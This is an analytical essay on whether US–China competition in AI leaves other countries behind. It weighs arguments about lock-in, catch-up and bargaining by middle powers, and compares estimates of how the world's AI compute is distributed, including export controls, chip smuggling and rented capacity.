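# Does AI competition between the United States and China leave other countries behind?

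## What the claim says and what "behind" means

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), to control the chips it runs on and to win over the countries that will use it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the American government has tightened its limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. By the summer of 2026 each government also had a bloc of partner states. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes the American-led Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China set up. Many observers also claim that this contest leaves everyone else behind.

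The best-known recent form of the claim comes from Winter-Levy and Leicht's *The AI Divide* (Foreign Affairs, February 2026). *The AI Divide* argues that the United States and China hold so much of the world's computing power, research talent and investment that other countries must depend on them for the most advanced AI. It also argues that those countries will bear the disruption AI causes, such as lost jobs and cybercrime, while capturing few of the benefits. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the world is heading toward this outcome, but they do not consider it inevitable.

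The warning is older than the present generation of AI. In *Who Will Win the Race for AI?*, published in Foreign Policy's Winter 2019 issue, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that the United States and China were pulling ahead and that the laggards faced grim prospects. That same year he told a conference that "most countries are being left far behind" in an AI arms race, according to YES's *Yuval Harari*. Harari thought the scarce resource was data about human behaviour, which American and Chinese companies would mine abroad and process at home, and he called the result data colonialism. Winter-Levy and Leicht focused instead on computing power. They reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to check the newer argument step by step.

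Winter-Levy and Leicht write mainly about middle powers. These countries, such as France, India and the United Kingdom, have wealth and state capacity but lack the means to build the most advanced AI alone. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of the term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, on the grounds that these countries are writing consequential rules for AI, whatever their income. Even this wider definition leaves out most countries. We may therefore learn little about poorer and smaller states from evidence about France or India, although the subtitle of *The AI Divide* refers to "most countries".

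### From chips to paid access

The AI models in question are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find these numbers by training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, which are buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Compute is the computing power these chips provide for training a model and running it afterwards.

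Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert counts of them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations (a million billion) per second at the precision common in training, and might sustain 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

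A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so the standard moves whenever a better model comes out. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at 10²⁶ training operations. Schwab and colleagues use that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and by their test no middle power does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, uses a looser test and gets a different result. Its sample is 164 "frontier models" released in 2025 alone, 147 from Chinese and American organisations and 17 from the rest of the world.

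A finished model still needs chips every time someone uses it. The company that owns a closed model keeps the weights to itself and sells access. Customers send their questions over the internet to a data centre, where chips compute the answers. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) contrasts this with the encryption software of the 1990s, which the American government could not contain once copies were circulating. The owner of a closed model can stop providing access. Customers also cannot stockpile the service beforehand, a point that Winter-Levy and Leicht make by comparing AI with energy and weapons.

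The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them without further permission. Users therefore don't depend on the developer, but they still depend on chips. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs data-centre hardware to run.

### Four senses of "behind"

A country may be behind because it does not produce frontier models, lacks secure access to them, gains little from using them, or has no say in how companies build them. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) argues that inequality between countries now depends mainly on their capacity to produce AI rather than their access to it. That may be right about power, but it doesn't settle which countries are better off, because a country can do badly in one of these four respects and well in another.

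Canada is behind in production. Its company Cohere trains and releases general models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the 10²⁶ line, along with those of the French developer Mistral AI. They rely on outside estimates of compute as of 30 July 2026.

The United Kingdom is an example of insecure access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments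 and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Britain is a close US ally and has courted the American AI industry harder than most countries, but its users still lost the models. The interruption was short, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the order showed that being a US ally does not guarantee access.

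A country with perfectly secure access may still gain little. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) describes a hypothetical health-care system in Jordan that is calibrated on American clinical data and misjudges the patients it advises in Amman. There is a concrete reason to take this example seriously. Developers shape a model's behaviour using preference data sets, which record which answers people prefer. The computer scientist Aditya Vashistha said that many of these data sets do not exist for most countries of the Global South, at a panel that Chandran summarised for the news site Rest of World in *The Great AI Divide* (2026). Price matters as well. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency, and these criteria may not favour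 the most capable model.

Ghana has had little say in international rules on AI. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none was African. Ghana and Cameroon joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was finished. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues more broadly that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and regulated. A seat at the treaty talks would hardly have let Ghana decide how a Californian company trains its models, and most richer countries cannot decide that either. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

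The European Union is thus behind in production but has more legal power over developers than any other jurisdiction in that sample. Winter-Levy and Leicht count Germany and the United Kingdom among the countries with high rates of AI adoption, although neither produces a frontier model. The Netherlands doesn't produce one either, but every maker of advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States cannot quickly build such machines itself. This gives the Dutch leverage in bargaining for access. China builds frontier models but cannot freely buy the best American chips.

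### Relative and absolute gaps

A hypothetical country has 10,000 H100-equivalents in a world that has 1 million, a share of 1 percent. A year later, the country has doubled its compute to 20,000, but the world total has quadrupled to 4 million. The country's new share is its old share multiplied by its own growth and divided by the world's growth, or 1 percent × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 percent. Its position relative to the world has halved even though its compute has doubled in absolute terms.

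The absolute amount of compute matters most for using AI. With twice the chips, the country's hospitals and schools can ask the same open-weight model about twice as many questions, whatever other countries do. Producing frontier models depends more on how the country's compute compares with the leaders', because the leaders set the standard. Suppose that training a frontier model took 8,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 32,000 in the second. The country could have trained one in the first year but not in the second, even though its compute had doubled.

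In some uses of AI, countries also compete directly. At the panel Chandran summarised, Winter-Levy said that in some areas of cybersecurity and finance, a state with an adequate model would lose to a state with the best one. Falling behind others in such fields can harm a country even if its own systems improve every year, but in other fields it may do no harm. A falling share of world compute is therefore weak evidence of harm unless someone specifies which activity it is supposed to affect.

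### Concentration, cause and harm

The claim that the competition leaves other countries behind combines three statements. The first is that AI capability is mostly in the United States and China. The second is that the rivalry between them concentrates it further. The third is that the result harms other countries, or raises the risk from AI for everyone, including Americans and Chinese. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

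Whether capability is concentrated depends partly on whether one counts developers or countries. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that frontier models are spread across many developers but heavily concentrated in two countries when those developers are grouped by nationality. That grouping is surely the right one for a government worried about foreign export orders, while a customer worried about monopoly prices would look at the firms. Capability might also spread over time, even with the two governments competing as fiercely as they do now, if open-weight models stayed close to the frontier and enough countries had the chips to run them.

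Readers most easily take the causal statement for granted. Winter-Levy and Leicht explain the two countries' lead as a cycle: compute allows companies to train better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. This cycle doesn't require a rival. An American company with a large home market and rich investors would have reason to follow it even if China had no AI industry, and in that case ending the rivalry would not change the gap. Rivalry can even spread AI, since each side wants partners. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan's government has also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". Countries may not be able to keep working with both sides, since the US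 State Department has warned that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it engages substantively in competing initiatives.

The phrase "arms race" tends to hide this question of cause. In international relations, an arms race is a competitive build-up of military power in which each state arms because its rival does, and faster than it otherwise would. Two states are not in an arms race just because both spend heavily on AI. Each must be spending in response to the other, and much of the spending on AI comes from companies seeking customers. Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the framing wrong and counterproductive when American politicians were already using it. ThinkTankWeekly's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a summary of a Foreign Affairs article, also argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same technological or strategic path. But military uses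 of AI are real, and export controls are plainly a move against a rival, so parts of the competition may fit the definition even if the whole does not.

Concentration does not by itself cause harm. Most of the world flies in large airliners, for example, though few countries build them. Winter-Levy and Leicht predict that AI will differ from earlier technologies, which countries away from the frontier could adopt gradually until they caught up. But Winter-Levy conceded at the Rest of World panel that the outlook would be much less bleak for many middle powers if good-enough open models served most purposes. Harm can also arise without the rivalry. In *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) expects the benefits of AI to gather in better-placed countries and the disruption to fall on the people least prepared for it. A country with an unreliable electricity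 supply would face that problem even if the United States and China were not competing.

AI competition could endanger everyone even if there were no gap between countries. If fear of losing led American and Chinese developers to release systems before testing them properly, the accidents could hit both countries as hard as any other, even if every middle power had its own frontier model.

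## The two main views on whether other countries fall behind

Almost all writers on this subject accept that the United States and China lead in AI today, but they disagree about what happens next. Some expect the lead to lock other countries into lasting dependence. Others expect those countries to catch up, prosper without catching up, or bargain for what they need.

### Why the lead could lock others out

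Winter-Levy and Leicht give the fullest statement of the lock-in view in a Foreign Affairs article. They expect AI to break the pattern of earlier technologies, in which latecomers gradually caught up. They describe a trap in which middle powers depend on Washington and Beijing, are exposed to AI's disruptive effects and have little influence over how the technology develops.

The trap depends on a cycle in which compute leads to better models, which attract users and bring in revenue to buy more compute. According to Winter-Levy and Leicht, the United States and China control 90 percent of the world's compute, so their companies start each cycle with a large advantage.

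A cycle of this kind locks out the developer that is behind only if a lead in quality brings in a disproportionate share of customers' money. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute, another has 10, and both earn enough to double their compute each year. After three years they have 800 and 80. The difference has grown from 90 units to 720, but the leader still has ten times as much as the follower. Now suppose customers strongly prefer the best model, so the leader can triple its compute each year while the follower still doubles its own. After three years the leader has 2,700 units and the follower 80, a ratio of about 34 to 1.

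Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that large businesses and national security agencies will prefer the most capable models. In February 2026 they judged that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had built nothing to match the best American and Chinese models, and they saw no sign of the gap closing. They cite the internet as a precedent, because Europe failed to capture its economic gains, and they think this explains much of Europe's decline relative to the United States. They consider that a mild case because they expect AI to transform economies more than the internet did.

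The United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, also draws on history but reads it differently. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* reports his warning of a "Second Great Divergence" that could leave some nations far behind, as happened during the Industrial Revolution. (Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period in which incomes in Western Europe, and later the United States, rose far above those in the rest of the world.) Gill's comparison supports Winter-Levy and Leicht's conclusion but weakens their premise. Germany and Japan industrialised late and caught up, but many other countries stayed poor for generations, so AI may be repeating an old pattern if it does leave most countries behind.

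Unlike an imported steam engine, which keeps working even if the government of the country that made it changes its mind about the sale, a closed AI model is lost to customers as soon as its owner withdraws access. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that losing access today would do limited damage, since few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depend on frontier models to function. But they worry that this dependence will grow, and that both powers have already used other kinds of dependence to coerce other countries. China has restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need, and the United States has used Europe's reliance on American military protection to extract trade concessions. In December 2025, Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with the United Kingdom in a dispute over British food safety standards.

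A government might respond by building data centres at home and running foreign models there. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that those models would need continuous updates to stay competitive, and that the chips would need maintenance and replacement from supply chains that the United States controls. The point about updates also applies to open-weight models. A hospital could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but if developers stopped publishing new ones, its model would fall further behind each year.

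The claim that these countries will suffer AI's harms without its gains rests partly on the concern that a criminal may be able to do serious damage with a stolen model, or with one far less capable than the best, while a defender may need the best model available and a close working relationship with the company that built it. Winter-Levy and Leicht worry about this most in cybersecurity and biological weapons. Workers in these countries could also be harmed. If AI makes foreign workers more productive, firms in a country that adopts AI slowly can lose business to foreign competitors, and people there may lose their jobs even if no local employer uses AI. Their government would then need money to help them, but it could not count on taxing profits that AI companies earn elsewhere. A country that stayed out of AI would therefore miss the benefits and still face these harms.

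Winter-Levy and Leicht doubt that middle powers can do much to limit harm from AI through regulation, because their rules have little influence on the leading developers and their officials struggle to understand the technology from a distance. The European Union is a counterexample. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, notes that large American technology companies have changed their behavior because they could lose access to the European market. But the article also argues that countries without independent capability can only use regulation to manage their dependence, not end it.

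Ereli reaches a similar conclusion from two theories of political economy. Structural power, an idea from the political economist Susan Strange, is the ability to set the terms on which others must operate. Weaponized interdependence, a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is a state's use of its position in a shared network to coerce the other members. Ereli applies both to compute and describes a world hierarchy of three tiers, in which middle powers have a shrinking set of options. Leicht had earlier put more weight on timing. His July 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, described the global AI order as still in flux and warned that other countries might have little room to choose their own course once Washington and Beijing had settled on theirs.

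Supporters of this view accept that it could be wrong in several ways. Winter-Levy and Leicht think middle powers might escape the trap by allying with one power, playing both against each other, building their own systems or controlling an input that the leaders need. They say their forecast also depends on two open technical questions, which are whether small differences in performance will prove decisive in economic competition and whether countries will still be able to stay about a year behind the frontier by imitating the leaders efficiently, known as "fast following". They also allow that smaller models could make AI cheaper to run, although each new generation of frontier models had so far needed more computing power than the last.

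Winter-Levy's other work also allows that other countries have choices. In *The Other AI Race*, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) urged the United States to promote its AI exports in the Global South, which makes little sense unless countries there can choose another supplier. By October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors were offering middle powers four scenarios rather than a single forecast.

### The case that the lead will shrink

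Bego (2026) challenges lock-in most directly. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead for now, but argues that AI may become multipolar, with several centres of development instead of two. Bego expects the gap to narrow because fear of dependence changes what governments and companies buy.

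The main example is satellite internet. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the American market leader. The European company Eutelsat had struggled to compete with Starlink, but its orders then grew as European governments and others looked for a supplier whose service Washington could not cut off. Bego uses the term "sovereignty premium" for the higher price or less mature product that buyers accept in return for political reliability. If customers bought AI in this way, Mistral could earn money with a model that was good enough, which would break the cycle that leads to lock-in. However, Eutelsat's orders show only that some customers will accept a less mature service, since Starlink remained far ahead.

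Bego expects much of the money to come from defence budgets. Cold War military contracts helped Silicon Valley grow and helped pay for semiconductors, GPS and the internet. Similar spending could support AI companies in Europe, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine, whose work could also be used in civilian products. Small countries may also find it easier to concentrate their limited resources when the government and the technology industry work closely. Ukraine already leads in one application: its drone specialists have helped Gulf Arab states and the American military defend against Iranian drones.

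A fall in AI investment could help smaller countries compete. Bego divides the competition into three races: to build the best models, to spread AI through the economy and to find new uses for it. American companies spend most heavily on the first. If investors were no longer willing to fund that spending, attention could shift to cheaper open-source models and to the other two races, where smaller countries have a better chance. Latecomers could also buy unused equipment at low prices and hire engineers laid off by failed companies, which Bego calls a second-mover advantage.

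The same crash could help the leaders, as Bego acknowledges. Surviving American companies might buy the cheap equipment and hire the engineers, and AI chips lose value faster than the fibre-optic cables that outlasted the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. Spending plans also showed no sign of a crash by September 2026, when Brookings reported that five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion that year.

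Bego calls the paper's conclusions "inevitably speculative" and warns that a multipolar field could break up into incompatible national systems. Bego also considers only the near term, assumes fairly steady technical progress and excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Winter-Levy and Leicht, by contrast, worry about AI that transforms economies and armed forces. A buyer who accepts a slightly worse model for office work might not accept one for defence against cyberattacks, so the sovereignty premium could rise steeply in the cases that concern them most. Bego's argument is therefore strongest if AI advances gradually.

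Other Chatham House researchers are less hopeful about the gap. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) take that dominance as given and ask how other countries can gain more control under it. They suggest specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several countries to guard against instability.

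### The case that countries can do well without catching up

*AI's Economic Winners*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the countries that build the best models will not necessarily gain the most from them. The article comes from a chapter of *The Geopolitics of AI* (2026), edited by the historian Hal Brands. It treats the spread of AI through an economy as fairly independent of AI development. A country with weak AI research can still deploy AI quickly if it has good internet connections, reliable electricity, usable data and interested businesses. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, for instance, use AI at higher rates than the United States.

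The effect on workers will also vary by country. American employers can cut jobs quickly, which may raise efficiency but could also bring painful unemployment and a political backlash against AI. European labour laws slow such cuts. CFR suggests that Europe may lag in AI development and deployment but suffer less disruption. This is the opposite of the lock-in argument's claim that the countries that fall behind bear the disruption. However, labour laws only protect jobs that domestic employers would automate. They don't protect European firms from foreign competitors that have used AI to cut their prices.

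CFR also describes countries that gain by supplying the leaders. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Japan produces about 90 percent of certain materials that chipmakers need. The United States relies on China for rare earths, while China lacks the best chips. CFR concludes that no country can win economically on its own. But a country that depends on selling one vital input is exposed when trade stops. In 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran disrupted supplies of energy and helium, a gas that chipmakers use, by trying to block ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

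India is CFR's example of a possible fast follower. It has many skilled engineers, a lot of data and a public digital system for identity and payments that companies could build AI services on. But it has very few data centres for its size, and its electricity network needs massive investment. The United States and China will each want India to commit to their platforms, so its success would depend partly on staying on good terms with both.

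Brookings is more worried than CFR about dependence. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of the technology, and says these countries are already late. But it argues that they can act together to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Under what it calls modular sovereignty, they would share the parts that require scale, such as large training runs and computing facilities, while each country controlled how it used the results. They would still cooperate with American suppliers, but would aim to have enough alternatives that no single supplier or government could dictate terms.

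Brookings argues that other countries have their best chance to compete in AI that runs physical systems such as hospitals, electricity grids, railways and ports. Buyers may care more about who controls the AI than about its price or test scores. Japan, South Korea and Europe also have years of operating data from their factories. Companies could learn from one another's data without handing it over through federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

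Governments would provide the demand. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One percent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money behind the EU's July 2026 tender for large AI computing centres. Brookings wants participating governments to commit a share of their purchasing in advance, much as early airline orders supported Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Companies could then borrow against the promised revenue. *Digital swing states* also takes Airbus as a model and proposes a partnership between India, France and Japan. That group's main asset would be a believable threat to switch suppliers if Washington restricted access. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that middle powers form partnerships around complementary strengths instead of seeking an AI independence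 they cannot attain.

The Brookings plan has serious weaknesses, most of which Brookings acknowledges. It would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. European governments compete over where to put facilities and whose company should lead. China is already strong in robotics. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings recommends as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain subject to American export rules.

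The United States might also object to the coalition itself. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. The draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a group of middle powers.

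Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, thinks countries can gain from the rivalry even without such a coalition. In The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), he says that China needs to win over other countries to build an alternative coalition, while the United States already has a strong network of allies. This gives power to what he calls "swing countries". Indonesia, which has nickel and copper that the technology industry needs, has joined the Chinese-led organisation but also wants to work with the United States. The Saudi company Humain launched a platform in September 2026 that runs on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

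Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) questions whether countries really have to choose between American and Chinese technology, since many have dealt with both powers for decades. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, advises Southeast Asian countries to keep their balance between the two, however uncomfortable, because aligning exclusively with one would leave them with fewer options and in more danger. But a country can bargain only while each power tolerates its dealings with the other. The Korea Times reports that experts think countries may be losing the freedom to choose. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington says that many countries do not want to pick a side, and that most may eventually lack a good option because they cannot build competitive frontier models.

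### Where the two views part

Most of this disagreement comes down to five cruxes, points on which different evidence should change a reader's mind.

**The size and trend of the gap.** Winter-Levy and Leicht saw no narrowing of the gap in early 2026, while Bego expects some. A few months later, The Korea Times reported that Mistral's new October model outperformed some advanced Chinese models. That is evidence against a permanent gap, but one release cannot establish a trend, and the comparison does not cover the best American models. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking may also depend on what one measures. According to the think tank ORF (2026), frontier research, compute and investment have become more concentrated in a few places, while the use of AI has spread widely across the Global South. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar" but treats the future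 distribution of power as uncertain.

Both camps say little about what causes the gap, although the cause affects what other countries should do. An agreement between the two governments could help everyone else if their rivalry is responsible, but if the commercial cycle is responsible, other countries would do better to pool their markets, as Brookings proposes. If Bego is right, hostility between states may also spread AI capability by frightening more of them into building their own.

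Lock-in happens only if the frontier moves faster than others can imitate it, or if small differences in quality matter a great deal. Brookings reports that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain. These models can help a country keep up in using AI while making it fall behind in producing it, because its own developers must compete with a product that is nearly free.

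An American order interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it does not show how often governments will use this power or whether countries that supply vital parts could deter them. Chan's argument depends on Washington and Beijing continuing to compete for partners. If each instead demands exclusive loyalty, Winter-Levy and Leicht's warning applies even to countries that now bargain successfully.

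Even a wide and lasting gap in AI production might do little harm if the gains go to whoever uses AI well. The harm also depends on how large those gains are. CFR cites a 2024 estimate by economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. If he is right, countries that adopt AI late will miss little. But his estimate predates the far more capable systems of 2026, and delay would do more harm if the gains are much larger. CFR is less optimistic about the poorest countries, many of which still need internet access, computing resources and basic digital skills. It suggests that they start with cheap, limited tools, such as software that helps doctors analyse health data.

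## How computing power is spread among countries

Winter-Levy and Leicht begin their case for lock-in with their estimate that the United States and China control 90 percent of the world's compute. Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so all such figures are estimates that depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

The 90 percent figure probably comes from a list of large AI sites kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on that list and China had 15 percent, which add up to about 90 percent. Winter-Levy and Leicht may have used another count that produced the same round number. If they did use this list, their word "control" goes further than the data support, because the list records where chips are and covers only a small part of the world's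 capacity.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate based on customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with 10 percent in the earlier estimate. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so the higher figure does not show that other countries gained ground between 2025 and 2026.

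### Four ways to count

A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Epoch AI's researchers find clusters in company announcements and news reports and record each site's location, owner and chips. Owners often do not say how many chips a site has, so the researchers estimate the number from its electricity supply. For example, Reliance Industries plans a 1,000-megawatt site in Jamnagar, India, which the researchers estimate would hold about 450,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

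The list works well for comparing individual sites but less well for comparing countries. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, estimates that the list covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The bank treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

A sample this small can mislead if researchers find a larger fraction of the clusters in one country than in others. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 60 in the United States, 20 in China and 20 elsewhere. Researchers find 20 percent of the American units but only 10 percent of the rest. Their list has 12 American units, 2 Chinese and 2 from elsewhere, so the United States appears to have 75 percent of the world's compute when it has 60 percent.

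Data on chip sales cover much more of the world. Nvidia publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mainly using what the company says about its earnings. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's estimated price to get the number of chips sold. If Nvidia earned $30 billion from a chip priced at $30,000, it sold a million of them, but if the true price was $25,000, it sold 1.2 million. To get total compute, Epoch AI multiplies the number of each model sold by that model's speed relative to an H100 and adds up the results. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents as of 8 January 2026, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. This total leaves out smaller chip designers and includes chips that buyers have not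 yet installed.

Researchers can learn little about countries from sales figures, but they can use them to work out who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips among large American cloud companies, the American developer xAI and Chinese customers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies also have data centres abroad, and Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Chips owned by an American company can therefore be located and used in another country, as when a French company rents chips from Microsoft in a data centre near Paris.

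Customs records show which country a chip entered, but they are easy to misread. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, calculates that the United States must import about 15 percent of the world's chips of all kinds to meet its needs, but official records show only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 percent of the world total. The Federal Reserve describes a similar gap for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. American imports under the customs code for graphics processors are far lower than Nvidia's production would suggest, and one plausible reason is that many processors cross the border inside servers. Counting broader customs categories would include those servers, but also equipment unrelated to AI.

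Two countries may also record the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although the trade data alone cannot prove it.

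Governments have records that outside researchers lack. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes licensing data that a US House committee released in November 2026. According to these data, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips may never arrive, however, and *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports to the mainland. United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and China separately, so whether those chips count as Chinese depends partly on which statistics are used.

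National totals can be even harder to compare. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, estimates that China has more computing power than the United States. None of the chip-based estimates comes close to that result. A national total could put China ahead if it included unused capacity or ordinary servers, which are of little use for training frontier models. National totals are therefore a poor guide to AI compute unless they list AI chips separately.

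| Estimate | Date | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Compute at known sites, by location | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to mid-2026 | Compute supplied, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Compute owned by five American companies | at least 71% | not given | not given |

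The 90 percent figure may be more accurate for ownership than for location. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's total, so China had about 9 percent of the world's compute. Adding the five American companies' 71 percent and xAI's roughly 3 percent gives 83 percent. The two countries would reach 90 percent if other American cloud companies owned another 7 percent, which is plausible. But these companies rent much of their compute to foreign customers, so ownership is a better guide to who could withdraw access than to who uses the chips.

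### Why estimates of China's compute disagree

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese organisations could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute as of April 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total includes chips bought legally from abroad, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that China's models would need for training and use, was nearly the same. Despite this agreement, ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if the number were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

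ChinaTalk compares its estimate with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's chip sales data. By this comparison, China had access to 14 percent of the world's compute, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. Even 24 percent is far below the American share, so CAICT's ranking could hold for AI chips only if researchers had missed most of China's supply. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

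Rented compute explains much of the difference between ChinaTalk's 14 percent and the customs estimate of about 10. The investor Stephen Wu explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Nvidia chips can sit legally in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, while a customer in the Chinese city of Shenzhen uses them remotely. ChinaTalk estimated in April that such rentals made up more than a third of China's compute. Removing a third of 2.8 million H100-equivalents leaves about 1.9 million, or 9 percent of the world total, so the two estimates roughly agree when both exclude rented compute.

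The customs estimate therefore overstates what other countries have. Eighteen percent of 20 million is 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China. If Chinese customers were renting about 0.9 million of those, they were using roughly a quarter of the computing power that the estimate attributes to other countries. This calculation is rough, partly because some of the rented chips may be in the United States, but it shows that counting every chip in Malaysia as a Malaysian resource would be misleading.

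These rentals have since grown. In November 2026 ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are likely Chinese, had added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents since January. It put rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because data centres abroad have larger clusters than those that use Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk had changed its method since April, when it estimated that rented chips made up "more than a third" of China's compute, so the lower November figure does not show that China was renting less.

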